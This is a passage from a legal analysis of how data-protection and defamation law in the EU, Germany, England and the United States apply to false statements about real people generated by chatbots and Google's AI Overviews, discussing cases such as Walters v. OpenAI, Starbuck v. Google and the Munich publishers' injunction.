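The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that little of the time since then has gone into the accuracy question. In May 2024 the Austrian authority attempted conciliation and said it would send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, if this failed. In June OpenAI replied to the access request, though noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it. The case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still showed it as pending in autumn 2026.

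noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint in Norway. It directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office had no real power over the model, citing a staff that consisted mostly of salespeople. By 30 June 2025, however, the DPC was the lead authority in this case too, according to noyb's case page, which still listed it as pending some 20 months after filing.

The Data Protection Commission has become the regulator most likely to decide whether a hallucination breaches the accuracy principle. Its review of five years of AI supervision, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

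### The Italian fine and its annulment

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because some of ChatGPT's information about people was wrong. It suspended the ban in April on nine conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which imposed a fine, repeats them. One condition required OpenAI to offer a tool through which people could have inaccurate data in generated text corrected or, where the state of the technology made that impossible, have their data erased.

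The Garante announced the €15 million fine in December 2024 and also ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, and had given people inadequate privacy information. It also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's handling of an information campaign ordered in 2023. The findings did not include a breach of Article 5(1)(d), so even if the fine had stood, it would not have settled how the accuracy principle applies to hallucinations.

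On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante lacked jurisdiction when it issued the decision. OpenAI's Irish establishment had gained recognition on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened the penalty proceedings but before it decided them. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed by that date and needed to send only continuing ones to Ireland.

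The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. It added that, under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to examine the infringements to determine who was competent to examine them. Because the court decided the case on jurisdiction, it did not rule on OpenAI's other nine grounds.

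ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) says that the procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That fairly describes what happened to the fine, but the judgment gives OpenAI no legal support for its views on training data or accuracy, and it does not bar the Irish authority from investigating the same conduct.

### Blocking an answer or changing the model

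OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it corrects inaccuracies where it can, for example by fine-tuning, and excludes the person's information from the output where that is not enough. In the Austrian case, it said it could block certain prompts but not correct the date of birth, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. According to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the EDPB taskforce also noted that OpenAI suggests people ask for erasure when correction is not feasible.

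A company has several ways to stop a false statement, and most of them leave the model as it was:

| Method | What the company changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block a name or topic | Software around the model | Misses misspellings and indirect descriptions; removes true information and affects namesakes |
| Add correct information to the model's input | The text the model receives with each question | Fails if the model ignores the information or the product does not supply it |
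| Fine-tune | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | May fix one wording of a question and leave others wrong |
| Retrain without the person's data | The whole model | Very expensive, and the model may still guess |

The technical case for blocking is that a hallucination has no entry to delete. Jansen notes that such statements are new content, not copies of incorrect training data. The model might have learned from true sentences that mentioned Holmen, Trondheim and children, and from unrelated reports of murders. Deleting the true sentences would leave it with even less information about him. Kalai and colleagues' work suggests that this could make false statements more likely, because models tend to guess facts that are rare in their training data. A model retrained without any mention of Holmen could still invent a crime for him if it had not learned to abstain.

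Changing a model's weights to correct one answer can affect others, because the model does not store each fact in a separate place. Researchers have also found that information that seems to be gone can return after further training or compression.

The technical argument against blocking is that the model can still produce the story whenever the filter fails. A filter that blocks the name "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" may miss a question about "the Trondheim father in the pond case". It may also cover only the company's own chatbot, and not the separate service through which other businesses use the same model. If the company has published the model's weights, anyone can run it without the filter.

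OpenAI has since added web search to ChatGPT, and the chatbot no longer produces the story about Holmen. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that noyb attributes the change to the search function and argues that the false data may remain inside the model. The original conversation was also still available when noyb filed its complaint. That copy is stored as ordinary text, so OpenAI could delete it without changing the model.

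Lawyers disagree about whether a language model's weights are personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, so the rights to correction and erasure apply to its inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. On that view, an effective filter removes the only inaccurate data. In December 2024, the EDPB said instead that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that it is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining them through questions, is insignificant. If a model fails that test, hiding an answer does not end the processing of the personal data in the model.

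Companies could also cite the Google ruling to argue that blocking an answer is the same remedy the Court ordered there. The Court required Google only to stop showing a link in searches for a person's name. The article stayed online, and other searches could still find it. But Google did not control the article, whereas OpenAI controls both the model and the filter, so it can reasonably be expected to do more.

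Blocking also removes a false statement without supplying the correct one. Holmen would probably accept silence about the murders, but Schrems wanted an accurate date of birth, which a refusal to answer does not provide. The company can reply that it no longer gives a wrong date if it gives none, and that Article 16 does not oblige it to provide a reference service. That reply is weaker if the company can block the date only by blocking everything about the person. A politician could then use one wrong date to stop a chatbot from discussing his voting record, a result that the GDPR's exception for freedom of information exists partly to prevent.

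The Garante's April 2023 condition offers a workable order of priority, with correction first and erasure only where correction is technically impossible. Whether correction is possible depends on the current technology. Chatbots now routinely add search results to the model's input, and a company could add a verified correction the same way whenever a question concerns the person. The chatbot would then give the right date for Schrems even though the model's weights had not changed. The company would have to keep a file of personal details for this purpose and distinguish him from others with the same name, but it could no longer simply say that correction was impossible.

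An authority can check whether such a measure works without seeing inside the model, by asking the same question many times, in different words and languages and through each service the company offers. If none of about 3,000 answers contains the false statement, the authority can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to questions of that kind, by the calculation used earlier for medical devices. The GDPR does not specify whether that rate is low enough for a false statement that a man killed his children.

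## What American courts ask in chatbot defamation cases

Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained to a regulator after ChatGPT falsely said he had killed his sons. An American in his position can sue for defamation and seek damages for harm to his reputation. In the American cases so far, AI companies have argued that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact, that nobody except the plaintiff saw it, that no employee knew it was false, or that it did no harm. They have rarely argued that it was true.

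### What a plaintiff has to prove

The elements of defamation vary slightly between states. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five for Delaware. Each raises its own question when a chatbot wrote the statement:

| Element | Question in a chatbot case |
|---|---|
| The statement is defamatory | Would readers take it as a claim of fact? |
| The defendant published it to a third party | Did anyone except the plaintiff see it? |
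| It refers to the plaintiff | Does it mean this person or a namesake? |
| A third party would understand its defamatory meaning | Did the conversation show that the answer was a guess or a joke? |
| It injured the plaintiff | Did the plaintiff lose work, standing or peace of mind? |

The plaintiff must also show that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which the US Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Actual malice does not require spite. The plaintiff must prove it with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

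If the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. At a newspaper, those people are usually a reporter and an editor who read the article before it appeared. Nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so plaintiffs try to prove the company's knowledge by other means, mainly the complaints they sent to it.

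### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl was hard to fool. He already had a press release about the suit and a copy of the court complaint. He also sat on SAF's board and was a longtime friend of Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. Loeb & Loeb describe the conversation:

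1. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately.
2. He then gave it a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not retrieve documents. It also told him that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, which was before SAF sued.
3. Riehl kept trying. ChatGPT eventually wrote that the lawsuit accused SAF's treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement, and identified this person as Walters.
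4. Within an hour and a half, Riehl had established that this was untrue.

OpenAI said that Riehl told the chatbot its reply was "false", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules*. But the Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, so the two sides gathered evidence. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. She ruled against Walters on the meaning of the output, on fault and on damages.

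Walters had to show that readers could reasonably take the output as fact. He argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people expect such a tool to produce facts. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without checking it. Riehl had received "flat-out fictional responses" before, had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew that the chatbot could not open the document. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Riehl testified he did not believe the accusation.

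Riehl had much better reasons for doubt than a general disclaimer. ChatGPT had responded that it could not read the document, and then produced a supposed summary of it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new neighbour gets no such warning, and Cason did not decide whether a line of small print would be enough for that person. The law firm Benesch therefore reads the ruling too broadly when it says that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted the claim.

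Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make false statements. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce hallucination "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this testimony. Cason also classed Walters as a public figure, since his programme draws 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and OpenAI's efforts and warnings also weighed against finding it.

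Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is so dominant that it essentially sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Smaller companies may find that standard harder to meet. Evidence that a company works to reduce hallucination also does not rule out actual malice. Those efforts lower its error rate, but a company with the lowest error rate in the industry could still know that one particular statement is false. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the accusation against him was false, so Cason did not have to consider that situation.

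On damages, Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him. American courts often presume harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because Georgia law requires a plaintiff seeking them to request a correction or retraction, and he had never asked OpenAI for one.

A commentary from the think tank AEI defends the ruling for giving AI companies a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to check what chatbots tell them. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to learn much from. He is probably right, since a plaintiff who says he suffered no harm would have had little chance even if a person had written the accusation.

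### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two AI developers. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had said that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025 and he dropped the case (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026), so no court ruled on whether Meta was liable.

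He sued Google in Delaware that October. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 24 July 2026 Adams refused. A judge deciding such a motion hears no evidence, assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and asks whether the plaintiff could win by proving them. Delaware's bar is especially low because success need only be possible, while federal courts require it to be plausible. Adams therefore did not decide whether Google's AI produced these statements, whether they were false, or whether Google did anything wrong.

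Starbuck alleges the following sequence of events:

- In December 2023 he complained on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He tagged the company and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day.
- In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini. Starbuck complained publicly again. The employee wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.
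- On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent written complaints, which Google's legal department received.
- Between 14 August and 17 October 2025 Google's AI produced the 22 outputs over which he is suing.

The outputs include accusations against him of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg. Some mention crimes against an ex-wife who does not exist. The claim that he was involved in the Capitol riot appeared on four days in August. Google did not argue that any of the 22 was true.

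Google's main objection was that Starbuck had not shown who else received the chatbot's accusations. It told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named "a single person who was actually misled", as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. This objection is serious because an accusation that someone coaxes out of a chatbot cannot change what other people think of him if nobody else reads it.

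Starbuck said that his children and colleagues had received false statements, and that two unnamed people had asked him about accusations they got from Google's AI. He also relied on the AI's own output, which allegedly stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that he was calling its AI unreliable while asking the court to rely on its output. Judge Adams replied that it was "at least possible" that the AI tracks its users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated into giving the number. She inferred that at least some of those users had received the 22 outputs.

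The AI had also allegedly generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called this theory "sensational" but accepted it for now as an allegation that supports actual malice.

Neither admission is good evidence. A language model generates a count of users the same way it generates a birthday. Unless Google had connected the model to usage records, the figure of 2,843,917 is probably a guess, however exact it looks. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), called such statements "red herrings" that are not evidence of the facts, but thought Starbuck's complaints to Google's staff could matter. The ruling lets Starbuck seek Google's records, which are a much better source. They may show who received each answer, and engineers can testify about whether anyone designed the system to attack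 him.

Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy would stop any reasonable person from relying on the outputs. Adams declined to rule on this yet because the record did not show the warnings' wording, how prominent they were or who saw them. *Walters* did not help Google because Cason had decided that case after the parties had gathered evidence. Delaware law also does not require the reader to have believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief alone would not have defeated a claim there.

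The court also does not know what the 2025 complaints to the legal department contained. Adams considered it possible that they identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people did nothing. Google replied that its lawyers do not control the model. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers have no responsibility for it, since managing such a system is "certainly a team effort". Starbuck will eventually have to prove who knew what by clear and convincing evidence.

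Finally, Google said Starbuck had not identified any damage to his reputation, which it considered necessary under the law of Tennessee, where he lives. Adams found Starbuck's emotional distress sufficient at this stage. Starbuck says he has received death threats and fears somebody will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit.

### Overviews that cite pages which do not support them

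James Keene worked as an FBI informant in prison, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that people who searched for his net worth in May 2025 got AI Overviews stating that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claims. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let most of Keene's case against Google proceed on 14 September 2026.

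Google relied on a disclaimer that AI Overviews "may include mistakes". Keene answered that his lawyer had run test searches and seen no disclaimer, and Durkin left this factual dispute for later. Google also argued that users could have found the error by opening the Wikipedia page. Durkin thought the citation would discourage readers from opening the page, because they would assume the overview summarised it. He distinguished the case from *Walters*, reasoning that someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for facts and has no particular reason to doubt the answer.

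Falsity may become an issue in this case. Durkin did not let Keene proceed with his claim over an overview that said he "was convicted of drug trafficking". Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and received a ten-year sentence, although the conviction was later expunged. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint, filed on 14 October, which adds several outputs that are closer to the truth. One said he got ten years for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy", but Keene says he never faced a weapons charge. A court ruling on that sentence would have to separate its claims and decide whether the false one about weapons does enough damage to matter when the one about drugs is true.

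Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota business whose legal name is LTL LED, alleges that Google's AI Overviews invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the company and four of its officers say that none of the linked websites reported such a lawsuit. They sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Google moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*.

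The company's case could be stronger than those of Walters and Starbuck. Court records can show whether the attorney general ever sued the company. If the court treats it as a private business, it may only have to prove negligence. If a customer saw the overview and cancelled a contract, the company could show both that a third party read the statement and that it lost money.

Plaintiffs had brought at least nine chatbot defamation claims in American courts by the time of the *Starbuck* ruling, by Volokh's count in *Reason*. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages over a chatbot's output, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The *Starbuck* and *Keene* rulings in 2026 awarded no damages and only allowed those cases to continue.

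### Whether Section 230 protects generated text

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 could end many of these cases before anyone gathers evidence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", so Google is not liable for linking to a libellous blog post. But anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as its provider, so the law protects an AI company only if the statement came entirely from somebody else.

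A company can argue that its model summarizes what other people wrote, much as a search engine shows extracts from web pages, and that the user's question prompted the answer. This argument is weak when the model hallucinates an accusation. If the accusation appears on none of the linked pages, as Keene and Wolf River Electric allege, the company cannot name another provider of it. The people who searched for Keene's net worth did not supply the claim about murders either.

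The argument is stronger if an overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a newspaper, because the newspaper is then the obvious provider. The law might therefore protect a company when its model repeats a false source, but not when the model departs from a true one. Many cases will fall between the two. Two of the suits Volokh counts concern mischaracterisation, such as a summary that makes a real event sound worse than it was, rather than outright hallucination.

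Cason did not base the *Walters* ruling on Section 230, and Google did not rely on the statute when it asked Adams to dismiss *Starbuck*. Google assumed, for that motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory. The nearest guidance on Section 230 comes from *Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media. The judge let the plaintiffs proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). That ruling is preliminary, does not bind other courts, and may be reversed on appeal.

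The answer also determines whether complaining to the company helps. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its protection for a user's post even after someone tells it the post is false. If generated text had the same protection, Google could ignore Keene's complaints without becoming liable. Without that protection, the complaints may be his best evidence.

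### General warnings and specific notice

AI companies want a general warning to defeat liability. They cannot yet build a chatbot that never makes a false statement, and Cason accepted that nobody could operate one if every mistake led to damages. A warning is easy to add, and it helps users who read it decide what to check before they rely on an answer.

But a warning that applies equally to every sentence does not help readers identify which ones to doubt. Suppose an employer with 20 good applicants asks a chatbot about one of them, and it replies that she embezzled money from her last company. Having read the warning, the employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the answer is wrong, which still leaves a 90% chance that she is a thief. The employer has 19 other candidates and no reason to investigate, so she loses the job even though the employer took the warning seriously.

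Volokh points out that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. A newspaper could not escape liability by printing "some of our stories may be wrong" on its front page. AI companies also encourage people to trust their products. Google, for example, says its search engine connects users to "relevant and reliable information". If a standard warning were a complete defence, every company would use one and, as Goldman observes, there would be nothing left to litigate.

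The opposing argument is that a company should become liable once somebody tells it about a particular falsehood. A good notice identifies the person and the statement and includes evidence that the statement is wrong. A company that has read such a notice can hardly claim it did not know. Notice may matter more for a chatbot than for a printed newspaper, because a complaint to a newspaper usually arrives after publication, too late to show what the editor knew at the time. A chatbot produces the statement again each time someone asks, so the company may already know it is false when the next reader receives it.

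Keene is a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. He says that he complained to Google three times in 2025, and that Google apologised and blamed its AI. In his new complaint, he alleges that Google showed an AI Overview on 15 June 2026 with the claim that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, almost exactly the same claim as in another overview a year earlier. If he can prove this, Google will find it hard to argue that nobody there knew the claim was false. ASIS International (2026) reports that Google lost the Munich case in Germany after leaving an overview uncorrected despite a cease-and-desist letter.

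A rule based on notice has problems too, because a complaint is only an allegation. If every complaint created a risk of liability, a politician could suppress a true story by complaining about it, since deleting the story would be cheaper for the company than defending it. Courts could make this abuse less likely by requiring evidence with the complaint, as the EU Court of Justice did for search results in *TU and RE v Google*.

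Telling a company about one falsehood also does not prove that it knew about another. Starbuck complained in 2023 about a supposed link to a white supremacist, but he is suing over accusations that appeared in 2025, after Google had replaced Bard with Gemini. His early complaints could show that Google knew its AI invented things about him, which might support a finding of recklessness if Google did nothing. They do not show that anyone at Google knew about the shooting accusation.

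A company may also try to correct an error and fail. Actual malice depends on what the responsible people knew and how they acted, so the company would have a good defence if it had tested its correction and watched for new versions of the statement, but not if it had only sent an apology.

Warnings and notice can therefore both matter in the same case, because a warning is relevant to how a reader understood the answer, and notice to what the company knew when it produced later answers. Neither would help the job applicant much, because defamation law does not require the employer to tell her what the chatbot wrote, and she cannot complain about a statement she has never seen.

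## How the burden of proof decides what is false

AI companies have rarely argued in American courts that a chatbot's accusation was true. In a German case about two publishers, Google argued that some of the claims in its AI Overviews might be true. Neither side proved whether certain claims were true or false. The court treated most of these as untrue but let one stand, because the publishers had the burden of proving that one false.

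### The overviews about two publishers

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher and its subsidiary GeraMond to other firms and to subscription traps. A search six days later produced similar accusations. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different business.

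The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyer used its online form. On 10 February the search still returned a similar text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business, but by then the publishers wanted a court order. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I granted most of the interim injunction they had requested (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

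### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German courts can order an "interferer" to stop violating someone's rights even if it was not at fault. The publishers therefore did not have to show, as an American public figure would, that anyone at Google knew the accusations were false.

A direct interferer causes the violation, while an indirect one contributes to somebody else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, classified ordinary search engines as indirect interferers. They have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. A search engine becomes directly liable if a reasonable user would think it had taken responsibility for the content.

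The Munich court held that Google had done so. The overviews answered the user's question in new wording, grouped the features of the supposed scam under headings and recommended how to respond. Most importantly, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection to the other firms. Google had also chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

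Google wanted the protection that search engines have. The Federal Court of Justice had justified that protection on the grounds that a search engine cannot investigate pages written by strangers and that the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court found that neither reason applied. Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting their authors, and people could still find those pages through ordinary links without the overview. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but they offered no evidence.

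A 2013 ruling on autocomplete did not help Google either. The Federal Court of Justice had held that a search engine normally has to act on its suggested search terms only once it knows of a possible violation. The Munich court distinguished a suggested question from an overview, which gives an answer.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that host other people's content, as long as they do not know it is illegal. The court refused Google this protection because the overviews were Google's own content. It added that a court can order even a protected host to stop a violation.

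The court also worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue. They had no case against the linked websites, which had never made the invented claims. If Google only had to remove obvious falsehoods, no one would be responsible for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

Finally, Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. Under German press law, a false headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overviews were complete answers with no sign that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to open every link anyway.

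Because the publishers had complained twice, the court did not decide whether a company's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains. But it refused to limit that duty to obvious violations.

### Ten statements, sorted into fact and opinion

People and companies in Germany usually have to tolerate true factual claims about themselves, even damaging ones, but not untrue ones. Opinions, which evidence cannot prove or disprove, have wider protection and need not be reasonable. If a statement mixes fact and opinion so closely that separating them would distort its meaning, courts treat it as an opinion when the opinion dominates. They then weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against the harm to the person or company concerned.

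The publishers objected to ten statements:

| Statement about the publishers | Type | Reason for the ruling | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use scams or dubious practices, or are known for them | Opinion | It relied on a false link to other firms | Yes |
| They have ties to those firms | Fact | An affidavit denied it and Google had no real answer | Yes |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Nothing in the customer reviews supported it | Yes |
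| The publishing house cites phone calls that never happened or sends unexpected bills after them | Fact | The cited article was about another business | Yes |
| They demand payment from people who have already paid | Fact | Google did not show that it was true | Yes |
| They often change names and web addresses to avoid identification | Fact | Google did not show that it was true | Yes |
| They do not unlock digital content that customers have paid for | Fact | Google did not show that it was true | Yes |
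| They cannot be reached by phone and ignore written enquiries | Fact | Google did not show that it was true | Yes |
| They work with a certain debt collector | Fact | The publishers did not show that it was untrue | No |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Not in the overviews | At most, readers might draw this conclusion themselves | No |

The first statement contains a factual claim, that many people know about the publishers' practices, but the court treated the whole statement as opinion because it considered the word "dubious" an evaluation. Google still lost, because the opinion depended mainly on the supposed link to the other firms. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not reflect anybody's conviction, and because Google offers AI search mainly as a business.

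The claim about subscription traps may not have been an opinion. The publishers had described such a trap as tricking customers into paid subscriptions without their knowledge, and evidence could show whether that happened. But the classification probably made no difference, because Google would have had the same trouble proving the claim as a fact. The reviews it submitted complained about poor service and badly handled orders, not about subscriptions people had unknowingly taken out.

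### Untrue for the purposes of the proceedings

The court described several factual claims as untrue "in procedural terms", meaning that it would decide the case as if they were untrue. For the claim about ties to other firms, it relied on an affidavit, which PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) attributes to the German publishers' and booksellers' association. Google had argued that it could not know whether the ties existed, although its own overview contained the claim. For the claim about phone calls, the court relied mainly on the cited article being about somebody else.

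The burden of proof decided the next four claims in the table. People who sue in Germany normally have to prove the facts behind their case, including that a statement is untrue. But section 186 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who spreads a damaging factual claim about someone unless it is demonstrably true. Civil courts apply the same principle, so whoever makes a damaging claim has to substantiate it. PPC Land presents this as the reason all the factual claims failed, but the court expressly put the burden on Google only for these four.

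As evidence for the claims, Google submitted customer reviews complaining about subscriptions that were paid for but not received, and forum posts complaining about unjustified payment reminders and changes of name and web address. The court replied that unknown people had written the reviews and that rating sites do not check whether reviews are true. Google also had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims in any way.

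The court therefore did not find that the publishers always unlock paid content, and some of the reviewers may have been telling the truth. The ruling settles what Google may publish for now, and a full trial with customers as witnesses could end differently. A researcher who used the judgment as an answer key and marked "the publishers unlock all paid content" as true would be recording a claim that nobody had established.

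The claim about the debt collector shows the opposite effect. The court did not think that working with a debt collector would damage a company's reputation enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the publishers had to show that the claim was untrue. Their affidavit did not mention the claim, and a sentence denying it might have been enough. Google may repeat the claim, although the court did not find it true.

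The burden would matter even more in a full trial. In interim proceedings, a party only has to make a fact appear more likely than not, and an affidavit can be enough. In a full trial, the judge has to be convinced. German law sets no percentage for this, but suppose that it means 90% certainty. Then:

- if Google has the burden, the court treats a claim as untrue unless the probability that it is true is at least 90%
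- if the publishers have the burden, the court treats it as untrue only if that probability is 10% or less

A claim that is 70% likely to be true would therefore count as untrue in the first case but not in the second. The burden of proof determines the result for every claim that is between 10% and 90% likely to be true.

The ruling on the four claims also affects summaries that have a source. Google argued that it had only passed on what reviewers wrote, but the court held that Google had made the complaints its own by rewording them as general statements. A rating site that hosts the review "I paid and never got access" normally has to act only after a complaint. If Google turns that review into "the publisher does not unlock paid content", it has to prove that statement. This is reasonable because the new sentence claims much more than the review. "Two reviewers say they never got access"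 would be easier to defend, although German law can also hold people liable for spreading someone else's accusation.

### One claim in three legal systems

English law also puts the burden of proving truth on the defendant. A claimant has to show that the statement is defamatory and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation, but not that it is false. Under section 2 of the Defamation Act 2013, the defendant can escape liability by showing that the statement is more likely than not to be substantially true (the "balance of probabilities" standard).

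Many American states used to have a similar rule, which the US Supreme Court restricted in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986). *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had reported that Maurice Hepps, whose company franchised convenience stores, had links to organised crime. Pennsylvania law presumed that the accusation was false and required the newspaper to prove it true. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this violated the Constitution, and that even a private person who sues a newspaper over a statement of public concern has to prove it false.

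Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that some people would lose because they could not prove that false statements about them were untrue. She preferred this to newspapers holding back true stories for fear that they could not prove them in court. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the rule would protect malicious publishers who know that the evidence against their story has disappeared. He thought the separate requirement to prove fault already protected honest newspapers enough.

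Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a caterer used to keep her waiters' tips at a restaurant that closed in 2009. The customer cancels a large wedding order. The payroll records are gone, the caterer denies the story, and one former waiter supports her while another contradicts her. The judge or jury finds both versions equally believable.

| Country | Who has to prove what | Result |
|---|---|---|
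| Germany | The AI company has to prove that the claim is true | The court treats it as untrue and can ban it |
| England | The AI company has to prove that the claim is substantially true | The truth defence fails, and the caterer can win damages if she shows serious harm and no other defence applies |
| United States, where *Hepps* applies | The caterer has to prove that the claim is false | She loses, even if the company was careless |

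All three courts have the same evidence, and none of them knows what happened to the tips. The American result is less certain than it appears in the table, because *Hepps* left open whether its rule covers defendants outside the media. A court would have to decide whether an AI company counts as part of the media and whether the tips are a matter of public concern. Some states require the plaintiff to prove falsity however a court answers those questions.

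The result would also change if the chatbot had only written that the caterer used an outside payroll firm. In Germany, she could still ask a court to ban the statement, but she would have to prove it untrue, as the publishers had to with the debt collector. In England and the United States, she would normally have no defamation claim, because the statement would not harm her reputation.

O'Connor's argument is weaker for hallucinations than for journalism. A newspaper usually has some reason to print an accusation, even if its sources won't testify, whereas a model can produce an accusation without any source. Suppose that 80 of 100 unprovable accusations in newspapers are true, but only 20 of 100 that a model produces without a source. Putting the burden of proof on the newspapers would suppress 80 true statements to stop 20 false ones, while putting it on the AI company would suppress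 20 true statements to stop 80 false ones.

These numbers are made up, and the argument does not apply to every generated sentence. If an overview accurately repeats a newspaper investigation, it is about as reliable as the investigation. A court could therefore ask the AI company for its source first, and require the plaintiff to prove falsity only if the source supports the accusation. Google would have failed this test on the publishers' supposed ties to other firms, since none of the linked pages mentioned such ties.

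### Other courts and the criticism of Munich

Four days after the Munich judgment, Berlin Regional Court II took a very different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a company that sold branded perfumes sued Google for trade mark infringement and unfair competition because overviews, and answers in Google's chatbot-like search function, AI Mode, listed cheap imitations of its perfumes. The company lost. The court held that users recognise an overview as a new format for search results and do not expect Google to create content of its own. It also found that Google does not control what an overview contains, because this depends on what other people have published.

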